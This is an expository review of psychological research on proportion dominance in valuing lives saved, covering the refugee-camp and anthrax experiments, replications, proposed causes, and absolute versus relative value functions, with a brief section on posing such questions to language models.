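# Proportion dominance in how language models value lives saved

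## What proportion dominance is and how it was found in people

Proportion dominance is people's tendency to give more weight to the share of endangered people a rescue saves than to the number it saves. Psychologists usually demonstrate it by describing the same rescue in two versions that differ in how many people are in danger. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) described a program that would supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees with cholera. One version placed the refugees in a camp of 11,000 people, the other in a camp of 250,000, so the program would save 41 percent of the small camp but under 2 percent of the large one. Students tended to judge the program more favorably when the camp was small.

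The reference group is the set of people a description presents as at risk. Its size, N, is 11,000 in one version and 250,000 in the other, while the number saved, s, is 4,500 in both. The proportion saved is s/N. If someone values saving s lives differently when only N changes, that is a reference-group effect. Proportion dominance in the strict sense also requires the proportion to outweigh the number. The clearest sign of it is choosing to save fewer people in order to save a higher proportion, such as 225 out of 300 instead of 230 out of 920. Many psychologists use "proportion dominance" for both effects.

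A value function is a formula for how much a person values an outcome. Researchers infer it from the person's choices or ratings. An absolute value function for rescues depends on the number of people saved (s) and not on the number at risk (N), so it gives the two camps the same value. A relative value function depends at least partly on the proportion saved (s/N).

### Effects that resemble it

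People are often insensitive to the number saved, whatever the reference group. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) cites an experiment on donations for polar bears. In separate evaluation, where each person judges one option alone, people were willing to give no more to save 200 bears than to save 100. In joint evaluation, where each person sees the options side by side, they were willing to give almost twice as much for 200. The experiment varied s, whereas a reference-group effect appears only when s stays fixed and N varies.

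The term "psychophysical numbing" makes it easy to confuse the reference-group effect, which is a pattern in people's answers, with one possible cause of it. Numbing means that people become less sensitive to each further life as the number of lives at stake grows. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues gave this name to their camp results, on the theory that 4,500 lives feel like less when the toll is larger. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still describes a single life as losing its value once a larger tragedy endangers many others. Other causes could also produce the reference-group effect.

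Framing an outcome as a gain or a loss changes neither s nor N, but it can sway people. Saving 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 is the same outcome as leaving the other 6,500 unsaved. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) describe the standard example in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman worded the same scenario in two ways, one in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of lives lost. Most people who read the loss wording chose the riskier treatment.

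People's greater concern for an identified victim is hard to distinguish from proportion dominance. In 1987 Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old American girl, was trapped in a well for 58 hours, and her family received over $700,000 in donations in the following months. Preventive health care for children could save hundreds of lives with similar resources, but raising money for it is difficult. Because McClure was both an identified victim and a complete reference group (1 of 1), the donations could reflect concern for the person or for the proportion saved, and it takes an experiment to separate the two.

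### The first experiments

Jenni and Loewenstein ran an experiment on four features that identified victims tend to have: people know vivid details about them, their deaths are certain unless someone acts, the accident has already happened, and they make up their whole reference group. For each feature, the researchers wrote a pair of scenarios, one with it and one without, and showed the pairs to 127 people, mostly students.

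The reference-group pair concerned road deaths. One program would save 25 of the roughly 50,000 people who die on American roads each year. The other would save all 25 people who die each year at a single highway interchange. Among the 86 people who rated the importance of each program separately, 44 rated the interchange program higher, 13 rated the national program higher and 29 rated them equally. Another 41 people saw both programs together and could call them equally important. Of these, 21 picked the interchange program, 3 picked the national program and 17 called them equal.

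The other features did worse. Vivid detail had no significant effect. Certainty raised the ratings but made no significant difference when people compared the scenarios directly. People rated preventing an exposure as more important than treating one, the reverse of what the timing explanation predicts.

Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledged that the road-death scenarios were not perfectly matched, since respondents may have read the interchange program as more effective, more believable or cheaper per life. Their second study therefore described a single project, with barriers and an overpass at a Pittsburgh intersection where cars killed two pedestrians a year. The versions differed only in whether those two were presented as 2 of the 4 people who died in accidents at the intersection, 2 of 112 in southwestern Pennsylvania, or 2 of 1,700 in the state.

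At Pittsburgh's airport, 121 adults each answered one version of the questionnaire. They rated the project's priority from one to ten, and the researchers adjusted each rating for how high that person's ratings were in general. The mean adjusted rating fell from 0.66 to 0.19 to −0.25 as the reference group grew. This drop of less than one point was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p just under .06).

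Identifying victims seems to increase concern for them independently of the proportion saved. Jenni and Loewenstein's conclusion that the proportion might fully explain this concern now looks too strong. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people were more willing to compensate others for lost money when the losers had already been chosen at random than when they were about to be, even though they learned nothing personal about the losers.

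The refugee-camp experiment compared the two camps indirectly. In 1994 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 undergraduates to imagine that they were officials of a small developing country, evaluating four programs of about equal cost. Two were the camp programs, and the others dealt with transport and unemployment at home. The students saw the programs in pairs and marked their preferences on a 13-point scale. Each camp program was paired with the same two domestic programs, but never with the other camp program. With preferences scored from −6 (strong preference for the domestic program) to +6 (strong preference for the camp program), the small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20.

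On the last page of the booklet, students answered directly whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp. About 44 percent chose the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent chose the larger, though nearly all of them had just confirmed that the two programs would save the same number. Few students gave either of two sensible reasons for choosing the smaller camp, that scarce water could start a riot in a huge one or that survivors there might catch the disease again. Only one mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of those used it to argue for the larger camp.

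A second study by the same group dropped the domestic programs. Each of 162 students read eight scenarios, one to a page, in which a plane carrying purification equipment could keep about 1,500 disease victims alive in a camp of 11,000 or 250,000 people. Students rated the benefit of sending the plane from 0 to 8, giving average ratings of 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would send the plane to a small camp 93 percent of the time and to a large one 59 percent of the time.

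Some students had misread the numbers. The researchers left out the 17 percent who thought the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps and kept the 23 percent who thought the opposite, so misreading cannot explain the gap. Riots or reinfection cannot easily explain it either. Those dangers should be worst in a large camp with hardly any other aid, but the students marked down well-supplied large camps just as much.

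One of these two studies has held up much better than the other. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated both with 4,799 online participants in the United States and Britain, over five rounds of data collection, and posted preregistrations. They report effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside.

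The plane study replicated twice, with effects of 0.62 and 0.24, compared with 0.55 in the original. The study with the paired programs failed to replicate three times. Each time, people preferred the program in the larger camp, with effects of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, whereas the original found an effect of 0.14 in the opposite direction. Because these three results outweigh the original, which came from 54 students, the best-known illustration of proportion dominance, 4,500 lives in one camp or the other, is the least dependable. Ziano and colleagues list the procedure for comparing options among the possible reasons for the different results, along with political ideology, knowledge and a preference for one's own country.

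### When a higher proportion costs lives

All of these experiments held s fixed, so a respondent could favor the higher proportion without saving fewer lives. A third study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues introduced a tradeoff in two steps.

The first step was a matching task in which researchers asked 165 students to imagine chairing a charitable foundation. Three medical institutions each wanted $10 million for a new treatment, each for a different disease. The diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the year before. For each treatment, the students wrote down the smallest number of lives it would have to save to justify the money. Someone who valued only the number of lives saved should write the same number three times, and 28 percent did. But 65 percent required more lives saved when the disease had killed more people. Among these 107 students, the median requirement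 rose from 9,000 to 60,000 to 100,000.

Those medians come to 60, 38 and 34 percent of the yearly deaths, so most of this group did not apply a fixed proportion either. Only 16 students, a tenth of the sample, held the proportion constant. Another 91 let it fall as the yearly deaths rose, though not by enough to keep the number of lives constant. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggest that such people start from a proportion that seems reasonable for the disease with the fewest deaths and then adjust it downward. The students who held the number constant required far fewer lives saved, with a median of 100.

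In the second step, the researchers told the same students that the three treatments would save 10,000 of the 15,000 (67 percent), 15,000 of the 160,000 (9 percent) and 20,000 of the 290,000 (7 percent). The students then ranked the treatments for funding. Most of the effect disappeared when they could see all the figures, with 60 percent now ranking by the number saved and only 16 percent by the proportion.

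Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, found that much more of the effect remained in joint evaluation. He gave 44 students ten scenarios, half in separate evaluation (one program at a time) and half in joint evaluation (both at once). In one scenario, someone has released anthrax over a city, and a limited supply of antibiotic can save either 225 of 300 people at risk or 230 of 920. In separate evaluation, students' support averaged 0.88 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for programs with the small reference group and 0.76 for those with the large one, although the latter saved five more people. Thirty-four of the 44 students showed this pattern. In joint evaluation, 48 percent of their answers still favored the higher proportion.

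The gap between 16 and 48 percent probably has something to do with how many lives are given up by putting the proportion first, which was 5 out of 230 in the anthrax case and 10,000 out of 20,000 in the medical ranking. The tasks also differ in other ways (one is a ranking of three options, the other a graded preference between two), so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bartels found about the same degree of proportion dominance in scenarios about natural resources as in those about human lives. On a scale from 0 (strongest preference for the higher number) to 1 (strongest preference for the higher proportion), 70 students in his second study averaged 0.37 for lives and 0.42 for resources. In a fourth study, he found the effect in other domains using a different kind of task.

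Individuals varied a good deal. In a third study, Bartels picked 54 students with extreme scores on a questionnaire that measures whether people rely more on deliberate analysis or on intuition. The analytic students averaged 0.34 and the intuitive ones 0.52, but thinking style made no difference in separate evaluation. Mata (2016) reports a similar limit in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*. People who favored the higher proportion deliberated less, but only when that choice saved fewer lives, as in preferring to save 10 of 10 over 11 of 100. These findings don't settle whether such a choice is a mistake, but when they looked back over the scenarios, 49 of the 70 students in Bartels's second study rated the difference in number as more important than the difference in proportion.

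Erlandsson's experiments show most fully how the response format matters. They tested seven influences on helping, including proportion, in ten studies with 9,187 participants. He distinguishes a weak form of each effect, in which two projects help the same number of people, from a strong form, in which the more appealing project helps fewer. For proportion, the weak form is a reference-group effect and the strong form is proportion dominance in the strict sense.

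Two of the ten studies tested proportion dominance by comparing medical projects that could treat all or nearly all patients in need with a project that could treat 6 of 100. Some participants rated one project, some rated both side by side, and some had to choose between them. For ratings, the table gives the high-proportion project's lead in points on a 100-point scale.

| Projects | Lead when rated alone | Lead when rated side by side | Chose the higher proportion |
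|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 against 6 of 100 (first study) | 35 | 23 | 84% |
| 6 of 6 against 6 of 100 (second study) | 28 | 29 | 77% |
| 4 of 4 against 6 of 100 (first study) | 29 | 16 | 46% |
| 4 of 5 against 6 of 100 (second study) | 24 | 12 | 38% |

When the project that saved a higher proportion saved no fewer lives, people favored it in every format. When it saved two fewer lives, they still rated it higher, even side by side, but fewer than half chose it. Participants who divided a budget between the two projects split it almost evenly. People can therefore rate one rescue higher but choose the other. In the other comparisons, one project solved the whole problem, so people may have favored it simply because they like complete solutions. The 4-of-5 project left one patient untreated and was still rated clearly higher, which suggests that a liking for complete solutions is not the full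 explanation.

Erlandsson tested identified victims in the same way and got different results. People showed some preference for helping three identified patients over three unidentified ones, but they did not prefer one identified patient to three unidentified ones in any format. In the ratings, a high proportion could make up for saving fewer lives but identification could not, which is further reason to treat the two as separate effects.

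### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model further so that the most likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models.

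A researcher can put the refugee-camp questions to such a model almost unchanged. In the prompt, the text that the model receives, the researcher describes one camp and asks for a numerical rating from 0 to 8. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can yield different ratings, so the researcher collects many replies and averages them. If the developer gives access to the probabilities, the researcher can instead calculate the average from the probability of each rating.

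In a choice task, the prompt describes two programs labeled A and B, and the share of replies that pick A measures the strength of the preference. Models can favor a label or position regardless of the content, so careful researchers also run each pair in the opposite order. A matching task needs only a prompt that states the cost and the size of the reference group and asks for the smallest number of lives saved that would justify the cost.

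Separate evaluation is easier to arrange with a model than with a student working through a booklet of eight scenarios, because the researcher can open a new conversation for each camp. Nothing carries over from earlier conversations unless the researcher puts it in the prompt.

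## Why people give weight to the proportion saved

Psychologists have proposed four main causes of proportion dominance. Proportions may be easier to judge than counts, solving a small share of a large problem may seem to achieve little, people may picture those in danger as a single group, or they may confuse relative quantities with absolute ones. More than one cause could affect the same person, but experiments can help separate them because the effect should weaken under different conditions for each cause.

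### Proportions are easier to judge than counts

Someone who reads that a program will save 150 lives has no obvious way to tell whether that is a lot, because a count has no upper limit. A percentage runs from 0 to 100, so a reader told that the program will save 98 percent of the people at risk knows that it could hardly save more.

Psychologists use the word "evaluability" for how easily people can judge a quantity on its own. Erlandsson recounts the standard example, in which Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two dictionaries. One had 5,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the new-looking one, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

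If evaluability causes proportion dominance, people rely on the proportion because they can tell whether it is good. The effect should then be strong when they judge one program alone and weaker when they can compare the number of lives it saves with the number a second program saves.

*The Affect Heuristic*, an essay on the role of feeling in judgment, describes an experiment by Slovic and colleagues on spending for airport safety. Two groups read arguments for and against buying new equipment and rated their support from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 in the group told that the equipment would save 150 lives. Support was higher in the group told that it would save 98 percent of 150 lives, although that is only 147 people.

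The airport study did not vary the size of the reference group. Its 150-lives version mentioned no reference group, so the result shows that a percentage near 100% attracts support. Explaining the refugee camp results as well requires assuming that a percentage near zero reduces support. That seems likely, but the airport study did not test it.

Erlandsson's experiments on seven influences on helping come closer to a test. When participants rated a single medical project, proportion changed the average rating by about 30 points out of 100. The descriptions printed the percentage next to the count, so participants did not have to work it out. Most of the other features he varied made little or no difference, and none produced a gap of more than 10 points. For example, projects that would treat six patients immediately averaged 73, and projects that would treat six patients a year later averaged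 70. When participants saw the same two projects side by side, the averages were 81 and 58.

Evaluability explains the results less well when participants could compare the projects. Seeing both projects consistently reduced the high-proportion project's lead in the ratings only when that project treated fewer patients. This is compatible with evaluability, because when both projects treat the same number of patients, only the proportion distinguishes them. But many participants still chose to treat four patients instead of six when they could see both counts, which difficulty in judging a count cannot easily explain.

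### A small share seems to achieve little

People may also favor a high proportion because they think the help does more good. Saving 2 percent of a camp looks negligible compared with saving 41 percent. If so, a smaller reference group should raise people's estimates of what the help achieves, without necessarily making them feel more for the victims.

Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014), in *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions*, gave 168 students six scenarios in which they could help a fixed number of victims from a small or a large reference group. When the group was small, the students were more willing to help and rated the help as more useful, but they felt no more sympathy for the victims. In a second study, 36 people compared four versions of one situation and were more willing to help the smaller the reference group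 was. Perceived usefulness, rather than distress, sympathy or responsibility, accounted for this increase.

Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2015), in *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect*, repeated the exercise and added two other effects for comparison. Perceived impact accounted for the effect of proportion, sympathy accounted for the effect of identifying a victim, and perceived responsibility accounted for people's preference for their own group. *Different Mechanisms Underlie the Identified Victim Effect*, a conference poster (Erlandsson, 2013), describes what appears to be the same proportion experiment. Forty people read four versions of an appeal for a vaccine that could cure 275 children with meningitis. The proportion saved had a large effect on their willingness to help (an eta squared of 0.54).

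All of these conclusions rest on mediation analysis, a statistical method for asking whether one variable affects another by way of a third. Let X be the version a person reads (0 for the large reference group, 1 for the small one), M the person's rating of impact, and Y the person's willingness to help. Leaving out random error, the researcher fits two equations:

M = i₁ + aX

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM

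The total effect of the version on willingness to help is then c′ + ab, where ab is the part that occurs through perceived impact and c′ is the part that remains when perceived impact is held constant. Researchers call the mediation complete when ab is clearly different from zero and c′ is not.

*The when and why of helping* (Erlandsson, 2016) describes the last study in the 2015 paper in detail. Each of 432 participants, mostly students, read one of two appeals for polio vaccine. One appeal offered to save almost all of the 500 children who die of polio each year in Botswana, the other to save 500 of the 60,000 who die in Africa. Participants rated their emotional reactions, the effectiveness of helping, their responsibility to help and their willingness to help. They then divided ten Swedish kronor of real money among this charity and two others. The Botswana appeal drew more willingness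 to help and more money, although it promised to save slightly fewer children. Only perceived effectiveness accounted for a significant part of the difference when the analysis controlled for the other two possible mediators, emotional reactions and perceived responsibility.

The researchers controlled which appeal people read, so they have good evidence that the appeal changed both the ratings of effectiveness and the willingness to help. They have much weaker evidence that the ratings caused the willingness, because they measured the ratings but did not manipulate them. Participants gave both answers on the same page, so someone who already liked the Botswana project could have rated it effective for that reason. The 168-student study is less open to this objection because it tested each causal link in a separate step.

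The meaning of "effective" matters even more. Erlandsson points out that people could mean at least four things by it: helping where need is greatest, keeping overhead low, making a large difference in one region or solving an existing problem, or saving the most lives per krona. The ratings don't show which meaning a person had in mind. Someone who means the third is right to call the Botswana project more effective, but then the mediation result shows little more than that people care about the proportion. Someone who means lives per krona is mistaken, since nothing in the appeals suggests that the Botswana project saves more.

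The studies also don't rule out a role for feeling, because the emotions they measured were distress and sympathy. Erlandsson also describes "pseudo-inefficacy," the finding that people feel less good about helping some victims when they know about others they cannot save. A large reference group could reduce that good feeling without changing sympathy.

Research on donations in general gives some support to the perceived impact explanation. In *Numeracy as a precursor to pro-social behavior*, Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2011) found that people who thought a donation would have more impact gave more, whether or not they were good with numbers. A mental image of the victim influenced only the less numerate donors.

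### Seeing a group or seeing individuals

Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, argue that how much the proportion matters to people depends on how they picture those at risk. Someone who pictures fifty sea otters as separate animals will want to save as many as possible, while someone who pictures them as a single group will want to save as much of the group as possible. If they are right, changing how people picture the otters should change their choices even when the numbers stay the same.

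They tested this with animations. Thirty students read five scenarios, each with a choice between saving more people and saving a higher proportion, such as 15 of 175 people or 14 of 17. Figures representing everyone at risk then moved onto a screen. Half the students saw the figures move together, and the rest saw each figure take its own path. In both groups, the figures ended up in the same rows and columns, and those the program would save turned from gray to color. Students then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for saving more people) to 1 (strongly for saving the higher proportion). The average was 0.56 among students who saw the figures move together and 0.34 among those who saw them move separately.

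Both groups of students saw the same numbers and the same final picture, so neither the ease of judging a percentage nor an arithmetic error can explain the gap. But the manipulation was modest. When 115 other people rated the animations from −3 (individuals) to +3 (a tight group), the marching figures averaged 1.84 and the separate ones 0.86, so even the separate figures looked more like a group than individuals.

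In a second experiment, 50 students rated each choice from −100 (morally forbidden) to +100 (morally obligatory). The researchers combined the ratings so that a positive score meant favoring the higher proportion. The average was 9 after the marching animation and −13 after the separate one. The animation had the largest effect on students who said the issue was close to their core moral convictions. Both experiments were small, and their results passed the usual threshold for statistical significance by only a small margin.

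*One life of ours equals X lives of theirs* (Mata and Vaz, 2026) also supports this, though only indirectly, because its questions concerned the relative value of lives in two countries rather than rescues. People were more willing to treat 1,000 lives in a small country as equivalent to 4,000 in a larger one than to treat one life as equivalent to four. The ratio is the same, but thousands of people are easier to think of as a collective. Mata and Vaz also found more proportional thinking when it favored the victim of a war than when both countries were victims, which suggests that people sometimes use proportions because they like the conclusion.

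Bartels and Burnett present their theory as an improvement on psychophysical numbing. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had compared that effect to Weber's law, the rule that the stronger a stimulus is, the larger a change must be for people to notice it. Bartels and Burnett object that such a general mechanism doesn't explain why people would treat lives and natural resources differently. In Bartels's earlier research, people who looked back over their choices more firmly endorsed saving the higher number when the choice involved humans than when it involved other things. The objection is not very strong, because the choices themselves had differed little between lives and resources, and Bartels and Burnett found no difference between humans and other animals in either of their experiments.

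### Mistaking a share for a number

Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, proposes that people confuse the proportion of lives saved with the number saved. A treatment that cuts deaths from a disease by 5 percent saves 5,000 people if the disease kills 100,000, but only 50 if it kills 1,000. Someone who confuses the two quantities may take a large percentage for a large number.

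In one experiment, Baron asked what people would pay for government medical insurance covering various diseases. They would pay less when more patients were incurable, although the number who could be cured stayed the same. In another, people said how much of a hypothetical government windfall they would spend on reducing risks. Their answers did not depend on whether the description gave a percentage or a number of lives, even though they knew some risks were much more common than others.

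Every theory here can explain the insurance result, which is another reference-group effect. The windfall result is more direct evidence on whether people confuse percentages with numbers, because people who kept the two apart should have responded to them differently. But people would also give the same answer to both descriptions if they paid little attention to size in any form.

Baron attributes the results to a general tendency to confuse proportions with differences, and finds similar confusions in children, adults, the news media and perhaps the epidemiological literature. Bartels and Burnett point out that the effect persists when people see both numbers and both totals, which it should not do if confusion were the whole cause. They add that people who reflect on the conflict between number and proportion do not consistently say that only the number matters. Confusion could still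 account for part of the effect when people evaluate each option separately, because nothing then alerts them to the mistake.

### Numeracy and deliberation

If confusion explained the effect, we would also expect people who are good with numbers to show less of it. The evidence is mixed. In *Same numbers, different meanings*, Kleber, Dickert and colleagues (2013) ran three studies of how people reading a charity appeal weigh the number of people a donation would help, the number in need, and the proportion helped. According to Mata's summary in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, they found that people with better numerical skills responded more to the proportion. Mata also cites one study that found no relation to numeracy and another that found none to scores on the SAT, the American college admission test.

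Mata suspected that these studies disagreed because in some of them, but not others, saving a higher proportion meant saving fewer people. In his first study, 100 students made choices such as whether to send a fire engine to a small house or a big one. Some students could save ten people with either option, and they favored the higher proportion 62 percent of the time. Others could save one more person by choosing the big house, and they favored the higher proportion only 35 percent of the time.

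Between these decisions, the students played 255 rounds of a game in which they won by drawing a red ball from one of two trays. Many people prefer a tray with 9 red balls out of 100 to a tray with 1 out of 10, although the odds are worse. They attend to the number of red balls and neglect the total, which is the opposite of proportion dominance. Students who gave up lives for a higher proportion chose the tray with more red balls but worse odds more often (a correlation of 0.41), although a general preference for proportions should have led them to the other tray. Mata takes this to mean that these students tended to follow whichever answer was more tempting.

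He also used the game to estimate how much each student relied on deliberate control (C) and on automatic responses (A). In some rounds the tray with more red balls also had better odds, so control and impulse favored the same choice. In other rounds they conflicted. Let H be the share of agreeing rounds in which a student picks the tray with more red balls, and K the share of conflicting rounds. The method assumes that control, when it operates, always finds the better odds, and that impulse takes over when control fails. Then:

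H = C + A(1 − C)

K = A(1 − C)

The control score, C, is H − K, the rate at which a student picks that tray in agreeing rounds minus the rate in conflicting rounds. The automatic score, A, is K / (1 − C). A student who picks the tray in 90 percent of agreeing rounds and 30 percent of conflicting ones has a C of 0.6 and an A of 0.75. Students who gave up lives for a higher proportion tended to have lower control scores (a correlation of −0.49). Automatic scores were unrelated to this choice. Neither score predicted choices when ten lives could be saved at either house.

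In a second study, 104 online participants answered ten questions. They chose the option that saved a higher proportion 92 percent of the time when it also saved more lives and 52 percent of the time when it saved fewer. Those who chose it when it saved fewer lives tended to answer faster and score lower on numeracy and on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. These correlations were modest, between −0.20 and −0.31, and they don't establish the direction of cause, since a person who sincerely thinks the proportion matters more has little reason to hesitate.

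Mata's distinction does not fully reconcile the earlier findings. By his own classification, choosing the higher proportion meant saving fewer lives in two of the three studies by Kleber and colleagues, so better numerical skills should have reduced the effect in those two. Numeracy may strengthen the effect by helping people notice the proportion, and weaken it by helping them see when to ignore it.

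School mathematics may be part of the reason people give weight to the proportion saved. Mata cites research on problems such as this one: Ellen and Kim run equally fast, but Ellen started later and has run 4 laps when Kim has run 12. How many has Kim run when Ellen reaches 24? The answer is 32, but students who have learned to reason with proportions often multiply and get 72. Time pressure makes this mistake more common but hardly affects answers to problems that do call for proportions.

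### Which causes could operate without feeling

None of these experiments involved language models, so applying their explanations to a model is an inference. Confusion seems the easiest explanation to apply, because it requires no emotion and a model trained on news reports and scientific papers would learn from some of the texts in which Baron suspects the mistake occurs. A model could also learn a habit of overusing proportions from worked problems and their solutions.

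Perceived impact could also be a judgment made without feeling, that a project is more effective if it covers most of those in need. Human writing often expresses such judgments, for example in the phrase "a drop in the bucket." Pseudo-inefficacy is different because it depends on helping becoming less pleasurable.

Evaluability can be defined with or without reference to emotion. A system could learn, without feeling anything, that 98 percent is close to the maximum and that people usually describe such figures favorably. *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, an article on the role of emotion in choice, uses a definition that presupposes emotion. It defines evaluability as "relative affective salience," meaning how strongly a piece of information stands out in feeling.

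Bartels and Burnett call their theory "colder" than explanations based on sympathy because it concerns how people represent the victims. A model that reads text cannot watch marching figures, but words such as "camp" or "village" might lead it to treat people as a unit.

A model could also reproduce the effect by imitation alone. If people's feelings shaped the choices and arguments they wrote down, a model trained on their text could give the same answers without sharing those feelings. So finding the effect in a model would not show which of these causes produced it.

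## Absolute and relative value functions for lives saved

Whatever causes the reference-group effect, a value function can express its size. The simplest absolute value function is

V = s^a

where V is the value of the rescue and a is a positive number that sets how quickly value grows with the number saved. If a is 1, every life adds the same amount. If a is 0.5, saving four times as many people is worth only twice as much. N does not appear, whatever the value of a, so insensitivity to the number saved cannot produce a reference-group effect on its own.

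A purely relative value function is

V = s/N

It makes saving 10 people out of 20 as valuable as saving 10,000 out of 20,000, which few people would accept. The students in Bartels's experiments responded to both the number and the proportion. A mixed formula allows for this by multiplying the two:

V = s^a × (s/N)^b = s^(a+b) × N^(−b)

Here b is the weight on the proportion. Setting b to 0 gives the absolute function, and setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives the relative one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

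log V = (a + b) log s − b log N

A researcher who knows how someone values many different rescues can fit this equation by ordinary regression. The coefficient on log N is −b, which is zero for an absolute value function. If b is 0.2, the same rescue is worth almost 50% less in a camp of 250,000 people than in one of 11,000.

The estimate of b depends on the response scale. If a person's ratings follow the square root of V, for example, both coefficients come out half as large as they should. The ratio b/(a+b) is safer because it stays the same under any such power transformation. It also determines which trade-offs a person accepts. Suppose one program saves s₁ of N₁ people and another saves more people, s₂, from a larger group, N₂. Under the mixed formula, a person prefers the first program when

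b/(a+b) > log(s₂/s₁) / log(N₂/N₁)

In Bartels's anthrax scenario, preferring to save 225 of 300 people over 230 of 920 requires a ratio of only 0.02. In the medical ranking task by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, ranking a treatment that saves 10,000 of 15,000 people above one that saves 20,000 of 290,000 requires a ratio of 0.23. So respondents who give the proportion modest weight could favor the higher proportion often in the first task and seldom in the second.

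The same inequality gives a range of ratios for most of the possible rankings of the three treatments. The third treatment would save 15,000 of 160,000 lives.

| Ranking, by number of lives saved | Ratio b/(a+b) it implies | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, then 15,000, then 10,000 | below 0.17 | 99 |
| 20,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 8 |
| 10,000, then 20,000, then 15,000 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 15 |
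| 10,000, then 15,000, then 20,000 | above 0.48 | 26 |
| 15,000 first | no ratio fits | 16 |

The mixed formula is consistent with the rankings of 148 of the 164 students. This is a weak test because the formula allows four of the six possible orders, but it shows that most of the students who ranked neither strictly by number nor strictly by proportion may not have been confused.

### Diminishing sensitivity to deaths

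A formula that doesn't include proportion can produce the same pattern. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues take such a formula from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Psychophysical numbing is this declining sensitivity applied to deaths.

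Let the badness of x deaths be x^g, with g between 0 and 1. If everyone in the reference group would otherwise die, a rescue reduces the deaths from N to N − s, and its value is the badness it removes:

V = N^g − (N − s)^g

With g at 0.5, saving 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 has a value of √11,000 − √6,500, or about 24.3. In a camp of 250,000, the value is √250,000 − √245,500, or about 4.5. The value falls by more than four-fifths because the curve of badness against deaths is concave. It flattens as deaths increase, so removing 4,500 deaths from a very large toll hardly changes how bad the toll seems.

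Estimates of the exponent g vary with the wording. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study of how people perceive war deaths that found an exponent of 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times the deaths seems about twice as great. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say about three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5. When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99. When g is 1, the formula reduces to V = s and the reference-group effect disappears.

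This concave-deaths account is hard to distinguish from the mixed formula by varying N. When s is small compared with N, the value is approximately

V ≈ g × s × N^(g−1)

which has the same form as the mixed formula with a equal to g and b equal to 1 − g. Someone with g at 0.5 who never thinks about proportions would therefore produce a coefficient of about −0.5 on log N. Baron's insurance result fits both accounts too, since extra incurable patients raise N and leave s unchanged.

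The two accounts can coincide. Gustav Fechner proposed in the nineteenth century that sensation grows with the logarithm of a stimulus. If the badness of deaths grew that way, the value of saving s of N people would be log N − log(N − s), which equals −log(1 − s/N) and depends only on the proportion saved. So even if a relative value function describes someone's judgments, that person may not have reasoned about proportions.

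The concave-deaths account depends on people thinking of a rescue as reducing a loss. If they instead count lives saved as gains from zero, prospect theory gives the absolute function s^a, which does not depend on N. Most readers probably do not assume that all 250,000 refugees in a camp would die of cholera without help, so when a description gives the number of expected deaths, that number should replace N in the formula.

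### Varying the number saved

Holding N fixed and varying s separates the accounts better. Under the concave-deaths account, the value of one further life is approximately

g × (N − s)^(g−1)

which grows as s approaches N. Under the mixed formula it is approximately

(a + b) × s^(a+b−1) × N^(−b)

which shrinks as s grows, provided that a + b is below 1.

In a camp of 11,000 with g at 0.5, the first thousand lives saved are worth √11,000 − √10,000, or 4.9, and the last thousand are worth √1,000, or 31.6. The mixed formula with a + b at 0.5 exactly reverses this, making the first thousand about six and a half times as valuable as the last. If a + b is 1, the mixed formula values every life equally, and if it is above 1, later lives are worth more, as they are in the first calculation. The test is therefore clearest when value under the mixed formula levels off as s grows. A preference for complete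 solutions would raise the value of the last few lives under either account, so the comparison should stop short of saving everyone.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested something close to this in their plane experiment. They varied both the size of the camp and how much clean water it already had. The plane would raise the share of the need met in a small camp from 5 to 50 percent or from 50 to 95 percent, and in a large camp from 5 to 7 percent or from 93 to 95 percent. The number of lives saved was the same in every case. Students rated the benefit at 5.73 on average when the camp already had substantial aid and 5.27 when it had little, which is the direction the concave-deaths account predicts. But they chose to send the plane about equally often (77 and 75 percent of the time).

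The effect on the ratings was also much smaller than the effect of camp size, which was nearly two points. With g at 0.5, the concave-deaths formula makes the later rescue about 1.8 times as valuable as the earlier one in a small camp and 4 times as valuable in a large camp. The students' ratings showed no such difference between camps. Ratings on a 0-to-8 scale need not track value closely, so this counts only moderately against the account.

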